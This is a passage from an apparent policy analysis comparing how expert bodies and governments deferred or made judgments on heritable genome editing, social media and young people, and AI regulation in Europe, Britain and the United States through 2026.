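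The American academies and Britain's Royal Society instead convened an international commission, which reported in September 2020. It proposed that any use proceed in stages, starting with serious single-gene diseases and with couples who had little or no chance of having a healthy genetically related child by other means. Doctors would change a disease-causing gene only into a version common among healthy people, and would not start a pregnancy until laboratories could edit embryos reliably. The commission found it "difficult to envision" a test that could show, before pregnancy, that every cell in an embryo had been edited correctly. It left each country to decide whether to permit the technique.

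In 2021, a World Health Organization committee published a governance framework that concentrated on oversight, including a registry of trials and a way to report suspected illegal or unsafe research. Such a system might have helped in 2018, when people who knew about the experiment had no obvious place to take their concerns.

A third summit, in London in 2023, again found that neither the safety evidence nor the public debate was complete. In May 2025 three cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year global ban on heritable editing, according to *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*, published by the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes heritable editing. The call carried weight because the organisations represent many companies that sell or develop gene therapies. Their leaders estimated that research on the risks would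 take "much more than a decade", so by that estimate the ban would expire before the research was finished.

### The science in 2026

Laboratories have made progress on the first test, largely through base editing, which changes single letters of DNA and cuts only one of the two strands. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Cambridge used it to switch off the NANOG gene in donated embryos to study early development. The same group had earlier found that standard CRISPR caused chromosome errors in embryos.

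Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University edited two well-studied sites in human embryos and posted the results shortly before the Cambridge paper appeared. The embryos had no large deletions or chromosome abnormalities, but most were mosaic. The team thought it would have to edit earlier, five to twelve hours after fertilisation, to prevent this. Embryos also stopped developing when the researchers delivered the editor as RNA instead of a finished protein.

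The study, published in *Nature* in September, found that early embryos repair single-strand cuts well but double-strand breaks much less reliably, according to IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026). The Prague institute contributed the protein editors. Egli's team derived stem cells from the edited embryos, which gave it enough material to examine the DNA closely, but that method cannot be used to check an embryo meant for a pregnancy. The Columbia researchers considered clinical use premature.

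This progress has exposed gaps in American oversight. The FDA clause blocks clinical trials but does not cover laboratory work. Congress bars federal money for research that destroys embryos, but Egli's team had private and foreign funds. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American universities, and that the Columbia work might have broken it. Egli replied that the toxicity the team found could not be justified without a medical need.

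### The companies

In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about plans to modify embryos at a company then called Manhattan Project. NPR described it as the first company to announce publicly that it would try to create gene-edited babies. According to a report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the company, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, and a Californian rival, Bootstrap Bio, both closed within a year because of money problems and internal conflict.

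Tie founded Origin Genomics in March 2026. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that the company promises to work only in the United States and comply with the law, and wants to show the benefits outweigh the risks. But the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie has pointed to state "right to try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, as a legal strategy. Another company, Preventive, says it wants to find out whether embryo editing can be safe. According to the Wall Street Journal, it has considered experimenting abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates.

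Few couples need embryo editing to avoid disease, so its commercial appeal may lie in enhancement. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, argued that the only real use of embryo editing was enhancement, such as making children taller or more intelligent. He thought a well-funded team could implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Many experts doubt that editing could raise intelligence, because it depends on many genes and on the environment, but parents might pay for an attempt.

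### Dialogues and parliaments

Public opinion is harder to interpret than investors suggest. A 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries found that majorities in all of them favoured gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would otherwise have. But majorities in 16 of those countries also considered scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

The Netherlands tried a more open method, a series of public dialogues held in 2019 and 2020 by hospitals, the Rathenau Institute (the Dutch parliamentary technology assessment office) and other organisations. Most participants had no absolute objection to heritable editing, but wanted strict limits and feared a slide from preventing disease to improving children. Sam Riedijk, a psychologist who leads the consortium behind the dialogues, later worked with colleagues to review ten years of public engagement studies worldwide. They found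 that the people in those studies were mostly highly educated and white, and that researchers often asked which uses people accepted but not why.

Germany's parliament had already made altering the human germline a crime in the Embryo Protection Act of 1990. In 2019 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, concluded that the germline is not inviolable in principle but supported an international moratorium. The Bundestag's assessment office and its counterpart at the European Parliament have published overviews of the science, law and arguments. The German ban stays in force unless parliament repeals it, whereas the American one must be renewed every year.

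### Whether consensus can end the deferral

The demands that expert groups made of the public have varied:

| Year | Body | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | First summit | "broad societal consensus" |
| 2017 | US National Academies | "broad ongoing participation and input by the public" |
| 2018 | Nuffield Council | No increase in disadvantage, discrimination or division |
| 2018 | Second summit | "attention to societal effects" |
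| 2019 | Authors of the moratorium call | Broad consensus within the country concerned |
| 2023 | Third summit | An end to "societal discussion and policy debate" |

"Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing" (2019) did not define consensus as unanimity or a simple majority, and left the judgment to national authorities. Near-unanimity is unlikely in any country, because some people object to any deliberate change to the human germline, whatever the evidence. Leaving the judgment to national authorities makes the test possible to meet, but it also makes it an ordinary political decision. Britain made such a decision in 2015, when Parliament voted, after years of consultation, to allow mitochondrial donation, although many people still opposed it. The treatment replaces a small part of an egg's DNA, and daughters can pass the change on.

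So far the wait has done little harm. A few couples have gone without a genetically related child free of their disease, but no one had a safe method to offer them. Researchers have also used the time to replace standard CRISPR with better methods. They have learned much less about what the public would accept. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, credits the American budget clause with keeping a limit in place while people debate, but thinks scientists are losing interest in the debate.

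Congress could leave that clause out of one year's budget without any societal consensus, and the FDA could then consider an application for a trial. The FDA would judge the risks and benefits to the participants, but no one would be responsible for asking whether society agreed.

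## Social media and young people, 2017 to 2026

Most teenagers already used social media by the time governments asked whether it harmed them, whereas almost no one was using heritable genome editing when experts put off judging it. In 2015, 94.8% of British 15-year-olds used social media before or after school, according to *Impact of social media and screen-use on young people's health*, a 2019 report by the House of Commons science committee. Most platforms set a minimum age of 13, but few enforced it. In a 2019 survey by Ofcom, the British media regulator, 21% of children aged 8 to 11 had a social media profile.

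From 2019 until early 2026, official advisers in Britain and the United States repeatedly found too little evidence to say how social media affected young people's health, and the platforms stayed open to them throughout. Australia was the first country to stop deferring, in December 2025, when it required platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Britain plans a similar rule for May 2027.

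### What the advisers found

Concern in Britain grew after Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen many posts about depression and self-harm, died by suicide in November 2017. In September 2018 the health secretary, Matt Hancock, asked for formal guidance on children's use of social media, including a minimum age for certain sites.

That year the chief medical officers, who advise the British governments on health, commissioned University College London to map the existing research, according to UK Chief Medical Officers' *UK CMO commentary on screen time and social media map of reviews*. The team found 82 reviews of studies, but Hancock got neither the guidance nor the age limit. In early 2019 the officers called the research "currently insufficient to support evidence-based guidelines on screen time", though they thought it justified a precautionary approach, as Northern Ireland's Department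 of Health reported. They added that the lack of clear evidence of a causal link "does not mean that there is no effect", according to The Week's *Is screen time safe for children?*

The Commons science committee reported at about the same time. Witnesses had told it that the field was young, and the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health found it "concerning" that there was "so little research" on something almost all young people used. The committee still called for a legal duty of care on social media companies, according to ISER's *Science and Technology Select Committee recommends industry action from social media companies* (2019). It also wanted companies to open their data to "bona fide researchers", according to the British Psychological Society's *What is actually behind the screen?* The duty of care would have protected children while the data helped researchers gather the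 missing evidence. The Online Safety Act, which imposes safety duties on platforms, became law in October 2023, almost five years after the committee's report.

The UK Parliament's technology assessment office, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, found "mixed evidence" on mental health in *Screen use and health in young people* (2020) and said it was "not possible to conclude that screen use causes reduced well-being". The German and European Parliament offices had studied mainly addictive use of digital media, a narrower question, in 2016 and 2019.

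In May 2023, U.S. Surgeon General Vivek Murthy, the government's leading public health spokesman, issued a warning about social media. *Social Media and Youth Mental Health* put use at up to 95% of teenagers and 40% of children aged 8 to 12, and said there was not yet "enough evidence to determine if social media use is sufficiently safe". That December, a National Academies committee reached a similar impasse. *Highlights for Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) reported that the committee had found too little evidence in published studies to say that social media changes the health of adolescents as a whole. Six private funders had asked for the study, and Congress no longer had its own assessment office.

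The two American findings are compatible, though newspapers could easily read them as opposites. Murthy asked whether social media had been shown to be safe, so he counted missing evidence against it, as the EU did when it banned titanium dioxide from food. The Academies' committee counted missing evidence in its favour because it asked whether social media had been shown to cause harm. The committee still made nearly a dozen recommendations, including new industry standards for design, transparency and data use (Lowry 2023, *To Minimize Harms and Maximize Benefits of Social Media to Adolescent Health*).

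### Why the evidence stayed weak

Most studies asked young people how long they spent on screens and how they felt, then looked for a correlation. An unhappy teenager may go online for support, so a correlation does not show which came first. People also misreport their use. In one study the parliamentary office cited, 42% overestimated their weekly internet use and 26% underestimated it.

Researchers then disagreed about how large the correlation was and whether its size mattered. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in Britain and the United States. They ran thousands of defensible versions of the analysis, because researchers making different analytical choices had drawn opposite conclusions from the same surveys. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Bullying and cannabis use were much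 more strongly linked to well-being.

Explaining 0.4% of the variation in well-being corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, which is small but can still matter across a population. Suppose we split a million teenagers into heavier and lighter users, with that correlation between technology use and unhappiness, and count the unhappiest tenth as struggling. About 11% of the heavier users would be struggling, compared with about 9% of the lighter users. If technology caused the whole difference, it would account for roughly 11,000 struggling teenagers.

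Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, who think social media has done serious harm, objected that the analysis averaged social media with television and girls with boys, which could hide a strong effect of social media on girls. Well-being may also not fall steadily as use rises. A British study of over 120,000 people aged 15 found no link between moderate screen use and well-being, and slightly lower well-being at very high use.

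Experiments avoid the problem of whether social media use or low well-being came first. Shortly before the 2018 American midterm elections, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They reported in 2020 that this group's well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with the control group. The people who deactivated also spent more time with family and friends and knew less about the news.

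The experiment is good evidence that Facebook made those users slightly less happy, but the result is hard to apply to teenagers. The participants were adults who had agreed to leave one platform for a modest payment, and their friends stayed on it. A teenager who leaves alone may lose touch with friends, which may not happen if the whole class leaves, so the experiment could understate or overstate the effects of a ban.

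By 2019, 92% of British 15-year-olds had a social media profile, which left few teenagers to serve as a comparison group. This resembles Buxton's law, the idea that the chance to evaluate a technology properly can pass before anyone takes it. The platforms also kept changing their features, so a finding about one of them could be out of date by the time it was published.

The companies held better data, including what each user saw and for how long. The Academies' committee wrote that researchers could answer only so many questions "without the platforms' explicit cooperation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Science doesn't yet support broad restrictions on teens' access to social media* (2023). In court filings that became public in November 2025, American plaintiffs alleged that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had found in a 2020 experiment that people who deactivated their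 accounts for a week felt less depressed and lonely, and had then stopped the project. Meta said the study's method was flawed.

Newer studies have helped a little. Health Professionals for Safer Screens' *The Hidden Dangers of Social Media* (2025), a campaign group's case for limits, cites the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, which follows thousands of American children for years. In that study, heavier social media use was linked to more symptoms of depression and other disorders, even in longer follow-ups, and the link was stronger than for other screen activities. Measuring the same children repeatedly makes it less likely that the link exists only because unhappy children use social media more, but it cannot rule out a third cause, such as trouble at home.

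In January 2026 the British government published a review led by Orben of recent research designed to show causes. A technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 4 February that it was "inconclusive", according to Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026). The executive summary, the UK government's *Understanding the impact of smartphones and social media on children* (2026), calls for urgent attention to severe harms to individuals, such as sexual exploitation and premature death, but finds the evidence lacking on the average effect on all children. Orben's team also notes that researchers who measure hours of use usually ignore what children watch and do in that time.

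### How politicians came to act

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had copied. One slide about Instagram read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure described girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and that on most other problems more teenagers said Instagram helped than hurt. The slide summarised a survey, so it was no better evidence of cause than the academic studies, but it had a much greater political effect because it suggested that the company had looked for harm, found some and not disclosed it.

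Bereaved parents made a similar case. In September 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed to Molly Russell's death "in a more than minimal way". In April 2026 Esther Ghey, whose daughter Brianna was murdered, and Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity named after Molly Russell, argued to British MPs that the companies would not change without new financial incentives and regulatory consequences, according to Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2026).

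More than forty US states sued Meta in October 2023, most of them in one joint case, accusing it of designing its apps to hook children. The first big jury verdicts came in March 2026. In New Mexico, jurors ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. These juries had to decide whether a company had misled the public or whether its product had harmed one person, so they did not need to know the average effect on teenagers, which the scientific reviews could not determine.

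Australia was the first country to pass a national ban. Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* (2024) helped prompt a plan for a state ban in South Australia, and newspapers and parents' groups campaigned for a national one. In October 2024, more than 140 researchers and child welfare experts signed an open letter that called an age limit too blunt. Parliament passed the law the following month, about a week after the government introduced it.

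Australia's minimum age law for social media took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalties. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considers that the law covers ten platforms, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

### Australia's first results

The government had arranged an evaluation before the law took effect, with Stanford University's Social Media Lab as academic partner. Researchers surveyed 4,121 children and their parents in November and December 2025, and about a quarter of those families again in March and April 2026. The main analysis covers 803 children aged 10 to 15, according to CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in under-16 social media account ownership*. These are the main changes that eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026)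 and Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reported:

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children using a restricted platform, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who think most others their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

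Account holding among children fell by about a fifth, but their use of social media fell by only about a twentieth. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being or offline activities, which is unsurprising because so few had stopped using social media.

Children could stay on the platforms without much effort. Among those who still had an account, 50.2% said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% said it had guessed their age wrongly. The platforms did remove, deactivate or restrict about 4.7 million accounts in the first months, according to Social Media Today, but a child can hold several accounts and open new ones.

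*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of 408 adolescents aged 12 to 16, also found that the early effect was small. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. Between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account.

The researchers estimated the law's effect by comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16. The two groups should be almost identical except that the law covers only the younger one, so a sudden jump in use at the 16th birthday would probably be due to the law. They found no reliable jump. However, they had planned the sample to detect a very large one, from 90% daily use on one side of the limit to 45% on the other, and could easily have missed a modest change. Daily use did fall from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15, while it rose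 from 80% to 89% among the over-16s. The method would also understate the law's effect if 16-year-olds used an app less because their younger friends had left it, since this would shrink the jump.

Ministers have defended the law by comparing it to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). But Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told the Science Media Centre that "a simple ban is ineffective". Three months is early to judge whether the law works. The regulator is investigating five platforms, and the government plans to double the maximum fine to 99 million Australian dollars. If enforcement becomes much stricter, later surveys will measure the effects of a different policy from the one children experienced in March 2026.

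### Britain and other countries

Other governments acted without waiting for these results. By September 2026, more than 20 countries had taken steps to restrict children's use of social media, according to a count by the news agency AFP in eNCA's *UK social media ban for under-16s set for May 2027* (2026). Indonesia began enforcing a minimum age of 16 in March, and Canada and the United Arab Emirates have announced similar bans. France's National Assembly has voted for a minimum age of 15, with provisions for parental consent.

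British MPs disagreed about the remedy. In May 2026 the Education Committee called for a legal ban on social media for children. The successor to the Commons science committee wanted the government to enforce existing age limits better, according to UKPOL's *Committee Urges Stronger Action on Social Media Harms*. In June the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a ban after a consultation that drew about 116,000 responses. Of the parents who responded, 91% backed a minimum age of 16, though people who answer consultations tend to feel strongly about the subject.

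On 8 December 2026 Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, set the starting date as 26 May 2027. The British rules target features that keep people scrolling, such as endless feeds and displayed likes. A platform can avoid the ban by changing its features, for example by offering a view-only feed. Companies risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

### Whether evidence ended the deferral

Politicians acted before any expert body had reached a firm finding on average harm. Narayan called the causal research inconclusive four months before Starmer announced the ban. Two months after the announcement, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology still wrote in *Impacts of social media on children and young people* (2026) that social media's effects "depend on who is using it, how and why". During the EU's halt on GM crops, by contrast, ministers withheld approval from products that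 scientific committees had judged safe.

Political pressure therefore ended the deferral, but evidence also played a part, because proof of harm to particular children had become much stronger. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee described this evidence as "consistent, strong and linked temporally to use", and blamed missing company data for the greater uncertainty about effects across the population. A government can reasonably act on severe harm to some children without knowing the average effect, as it does with dangerous toys.

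But this justifies less than the bans' supporters sometimes suggest. If the worst harms come from predators, bullying and posts about self-harm, the obvious remedies are rules about contact and content. A ban on accounts for all under-16s makes more sense if ordinary use is harmful too, which researchers have not established.

### What the delay cost

If the harm was real, children suffered it while advisory bodies deferred judgment, and no one can say how large it was. The effect of waiting is harder to estimate than it was for GM crops or nanomaterials, because estimates differ on whether ordinary use does significant harm. A few deaths and cases of exploitation are well documented, but an early age limit would not necessarily have prevented them, given how easily Australian children have stayed on the platforms despite their country's limit.

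It is easier to see what governments lost by not acting on the committee's 2019 advice. They could have made platforms enforce their own minimum age of 13 and share data with independent researchers without knowing the average effect of social media. If companies had opened their data then, researchers could have spent seven years studying which features and posts did harm. In 2026 MPs were still complaining about the lack of this data.

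The delay also made platforms harder for governments to regulate, as Collingridge would have predicted. Platforms that had checked ages from the start would have had few under-age accounts to find. By 2025, platforms in Australia had to identify millions of existing under-age accounts, and children's friendships, clubs and hobbies depended on the apps. Legislators now cite this delay when they debate artificial intelligence.

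The bans may also be the wrong remedy. POST's 2020 briefing cited a survey in which 83% of American teenagers said social media made them feel more connected to their friends, and noted that online communities matter particularly to young people from minority groups. A ban takes these benefits away from children who were doing well. The first Australian survey also found that children used messaging platforms and online games more often than before. More parents were unaware of their children's social media use, which could make it harder for a child in trouble to ask for help.

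But supporters argue that a ban solves a problem no family can solve alone, since a child who stays off social media while everyone else uses it misses out. There is some sign of this in Australia, where the share of children who thought those without social media were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. If that change continues, it may matter more than the drop in accounts, because it makes leaving social media easier.

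A ban on accounts is fairly easy to reverse, so trying one is less risky than approving a crop that spreads. Age-checking systems may be harder to remove, since adults also have to prove their age and companies will have built their services around the checks. Australia has at least arranged to study its ban. Researchers will survey families until late 2027, and the law requires an independent review.

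Lawmakers are also starting to regulate platform design. In November 2026 Australia passed laws that will let users opt out of recommendation algorithms and require companies to remove harmful features, according to ABC News' *UK social media ban for under-16s to begin in May 2027* (2026). If platforms in Britain change their feeds to escape the ban, and the companies let researchers see the data, comparing children's experience before and after could show which features do harm.

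## Artificial intelligence, 2017 to 2026

Parliaments examined artificial intelligence (AI) earlier in its spread than they had social media. The French and British parliaments both had expert reports on AI by April 2018, more than four years before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Neither report recommended a general law.

### What the advisers proposed instead of a law

In March 2017, the French parliament's technology assessment office unanimously adopted *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*, a report by two of its members, de Ganay and Gillot. The report advised against too strong a legal constraint on AI research and favored European or international rules over French ones. It proposed a charter for AI and robotics, ethics courses for some specialist students, and a national institute to lead public debate on ethical principles. It left open how to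 regulate AI products.

De Ganay and Gillot were much firmer about extreme risks. They found no serious argument in the January 2015 open letter, signed by 700 researchers and entrepreneurs, that warned of AI's dangers. They saw no short- or medium-term risk of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and called predictions that it was imminent a fantasy. That judgment now looks overconfident. Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that two of OpenAI's leaders wrote of approaching superintelligence in December 2026. Company leaders have an interest in saying so, but by then members of Congress were drafting rules for AI that builds better AI.

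De Ganay and Gillot had also asked for continuous monitoring of the technology. The office's follow-up report came more than seven years later, after the presidents of both chambers asked for one, according to the minutes of the Assemblée nationale. They made the request as part of the office's fortieth anniversary in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT appeared. The new report, by Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, compared France's AI strategy with almost 20 others and made 18 recommendations, five of them for an international summit in Paris in February 2025.

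In Britain, a House of Lords committee concluded in April 2018 that blanket AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate for the time being, because existing sector regulators were best placed to judge what their sectors needed. Cooley (2018), a law firm that had given evidence to the committee, thought this the most important finding for manufacturers. According to Bird & Bird's *Artificial Intelligence in the UK*, the committee also saw no need for an AI regulator. It wanted people to have more control over their data, schools to teach about AI, and the government to prevent a few technology companies from monopolising the field. It also proposed a cross-sector code of ethics, which McCarthy Tétrault's *To Lead in AI, House of Lords Urges UK to stay nimble* describes as part of a plan to make Britain a pioneer in ethical AI. The committee did not specify what would later make regulation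 appropriate.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does some of the work of the assessment office Congress closed in 1995, published its own AI assessment in March 2018. The assessment reported on a forum where experts suggested that policymakers make data easier to share and consider regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out products under a regulator's supervision. GAO listed these options without recommending a law or calling one premature. In 2021 it published a framework for federal agencies to check their AI systems.

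### The German study of ChatGPT

Advisers had much less time to respond to ChatGPT. It had a million users within five days of its release on 30 November 2022 and 100 million a month by early February 2023. Instagram took two and a half years to reach 100 million. That February the Bundestag's research committee asked its assessment office, TAB, for a study, and Albrecht delivered *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (2023) on 21 April. The committee questioned experts in public five days later, according to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2024).

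Albrecht offered legislators few concrete options, because the field was young and moving fast, and instead set out questions for further observation. Nobody could yet foresee where people would use such systems. Albrecht still thought it appropriate for the state to set the conditions for developing and using language models, since they affect how people handle knowledge and live together. The most urgent needs were openness about training data and model behaviour, a way to recognise AI-generated text, and protection of users' data.

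The EU was already negotiating a law, so Albrecht concentrated on what could be done in the meantime. Officials could look for acute gaps that existing law might close, write guidelines for public administration, and use voluntary rules, which might work quickly. Researchers could monitor the technology continuously and develop better tests. This resembles the British academies' 2004 advice on nanomaterials, which also separated urgent precautions from questions that needed more research.

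The German government was more reticent. According to a 2023 Bundestag paper, when members of the far-right AfD asked whether ChatGPT's risks outweighed its opportunities in any area, the government answered that the science did not yet allow a conclusive assessment. That was true, but Albrecht had shown that one could still say which measures were urgent.

### A deferral inside the AI Act

The law Albrecht was waiting for had itself nearly postponed the question. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by the risk of their use, banning some uses and imposing duties on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and so do not belong to any one use.

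The member states saw the gap during negotiations. The Council, which represents them, wanted the high-risk duties to cover general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk ways. But the duties would apply only after the Commission had adopted a further act adapting them to these systems, no later than 18 months after the law entered into force. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *ChatGPT and its regulation under the AI Act* dates this position to 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

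This deferral was well made because it named a responsible body and a deadline, but the Commission had missed such deadlines before. It was more than seven years late in revising its definition of a nanomaterial and never issued its promised guidance on gene-edited plants.

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the EU "scrambled to modify" its law to cover generative models. The final Act, published in July 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models. Their developers must document them and publish a summary of the training data, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and fines for breaking them became possible in August 2026. The timeline below draws on the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide its researchers updated in October 2026, and on the Council's text.

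| Date | General-purpose models | High-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | No separate rules | Duties proposed |
| November 2022 | Council leaves details to a later act | Duties kept |
| July 2024 | Own chapter in the final Act | Duties due in August 2026 and August 2027 |
| August 2025 | Duties apply | Still waiting |
| Mid-2026 | Fines about to become possible | Duties moved to December 2027 and August 2028 |

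Luck played a large part. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT two years later, the Act would probably have passed with the Council's deferral in it, and the rules for chatbots would have depended on the Commission meeting its deadline.

The rules that legislators added late took effect before those that had been in the proposal from the start. The high-risk duties depend on technical standards that tell companies how to comply. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these in May 2023. The bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The Commission relied on a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models and has not yet requested any standards for them.

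In mid-2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems by sixteen months, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, by twelve. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. Raposo considers the duties excessive, and postponing them does not reduce them. This is a fair criticism of the postponement as a remedy for overregulation, but less fair as a criticism of postponing at all, since companies can hardly follow standards that do not exist. The delay will be useful if the standards bodies finish the standards before the new dates, but their record so far is poor.

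### Britain's missing law

British governments largely followed the Lords committee's 2018 advice and left AI to each sector's regulators. In February 2024 another Lords committee, reporting on large language models, supported this approach but thought the government had recently moved "too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety", according to Lewis Silkin (2024), a law firm.

One member of the 2018 committee, Lord Holmes, had changed course by then. He now points to the surge in interest since ChatGPT and argues for "right sized" regulation. Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024) records that in March 2024, when the Lords first debated a bill he had introduced, he told members they did not have to choose between heavy rules and a free hand. The bill did not become law, and private members' bills seldom do without government support.

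Labour won the election that July after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In November 2025 a peer asked for an AI bill, citing a survey in which 72% of people said specific regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that "AI is already regulated in the UK" according to its context (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). In June 2026 the Labour peer Baroness Alexander told the Lords that regulation across sectors would come and "the question is simply: when?" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

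The minister's answer was accurate but incomplete. Data protection and equality law apply to a company that uses AI to reject job applicants, but a sector regulator has little reason to examine a general-purpose model before its release, because the model does not yet belong to any sector.

### The proposals in Congress

Congress has produced many AI bills and passed few. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The draft Great American AI Act combined a voluntary federal testing programme with a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal safety framework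 yet proposed, but thought the bar on state laws would make it do more harm than good.

Politics had shifted by then, a change Bullock traces to April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented abilities in cyber operations. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about the security risks of AI and trying to block state safety laws. In June, Baroness Alexander told the Lords that the president had just ordered companies to submit new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, for review. Politicians therefore responded to a demonstrated ability before anyone had shown widespread harm from it, whereas with social media they acted after harm to individual children had been well documented.

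By 4 December 2026 three serious bills on frontier AI were on the table, none of them law. All would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences:

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
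| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required | Models must meet government standards |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Limits on the pace of development | Not directly | Not directly | Regulator may set them |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, a delay Hashim and colleagues consider very long at the current pace of AI development. But the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, so the draft at least separates urgent powers from those that need preparation.

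According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. American companies are therefore already under some control, but a later president could revoke an order without asking Congress.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* exists largely to help governments with this problem. The countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the series. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Like the old American assessment office, the experts supply information and make no specific policy recommendations, according to an Australian government page (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International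 AI safety report 2026*, 2025).

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for a choice governments face because AI systems quickly become more capable, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. In a passage quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2026), they warn that hasty rules may lock in measures that do not work, and that governments that wait for proof may expose people to serious harm.

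Collingridge's dilemma of control concerns technologies that become hard to change. Bengio and colleagues add that a bad rule can also become hard to change, because companies build their compliance around it and officials defend it. A rule that lawmakers can easily revise is therefore less risky to adopt early. They also point out that some risks are already causing documented harm. For those risks, a government no longer faces the evidence dilemma of choosing between acting early and waiting for evidence.

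### How much evidence a rule needs

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophes. Newsom wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress who opposed the bill, wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties.

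Others gave more general reasons for a high standard of evidence. The investor Martin Casado wanted to keep existing rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that probabilities of catastrophe from very advanced AI are meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate them. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued more narrowly that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard if a policy is "highly committal".

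Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote all of these people to disagree with them. They accept that policy needs evidence, but argue that the existing evidence is biased towards some risks over others.

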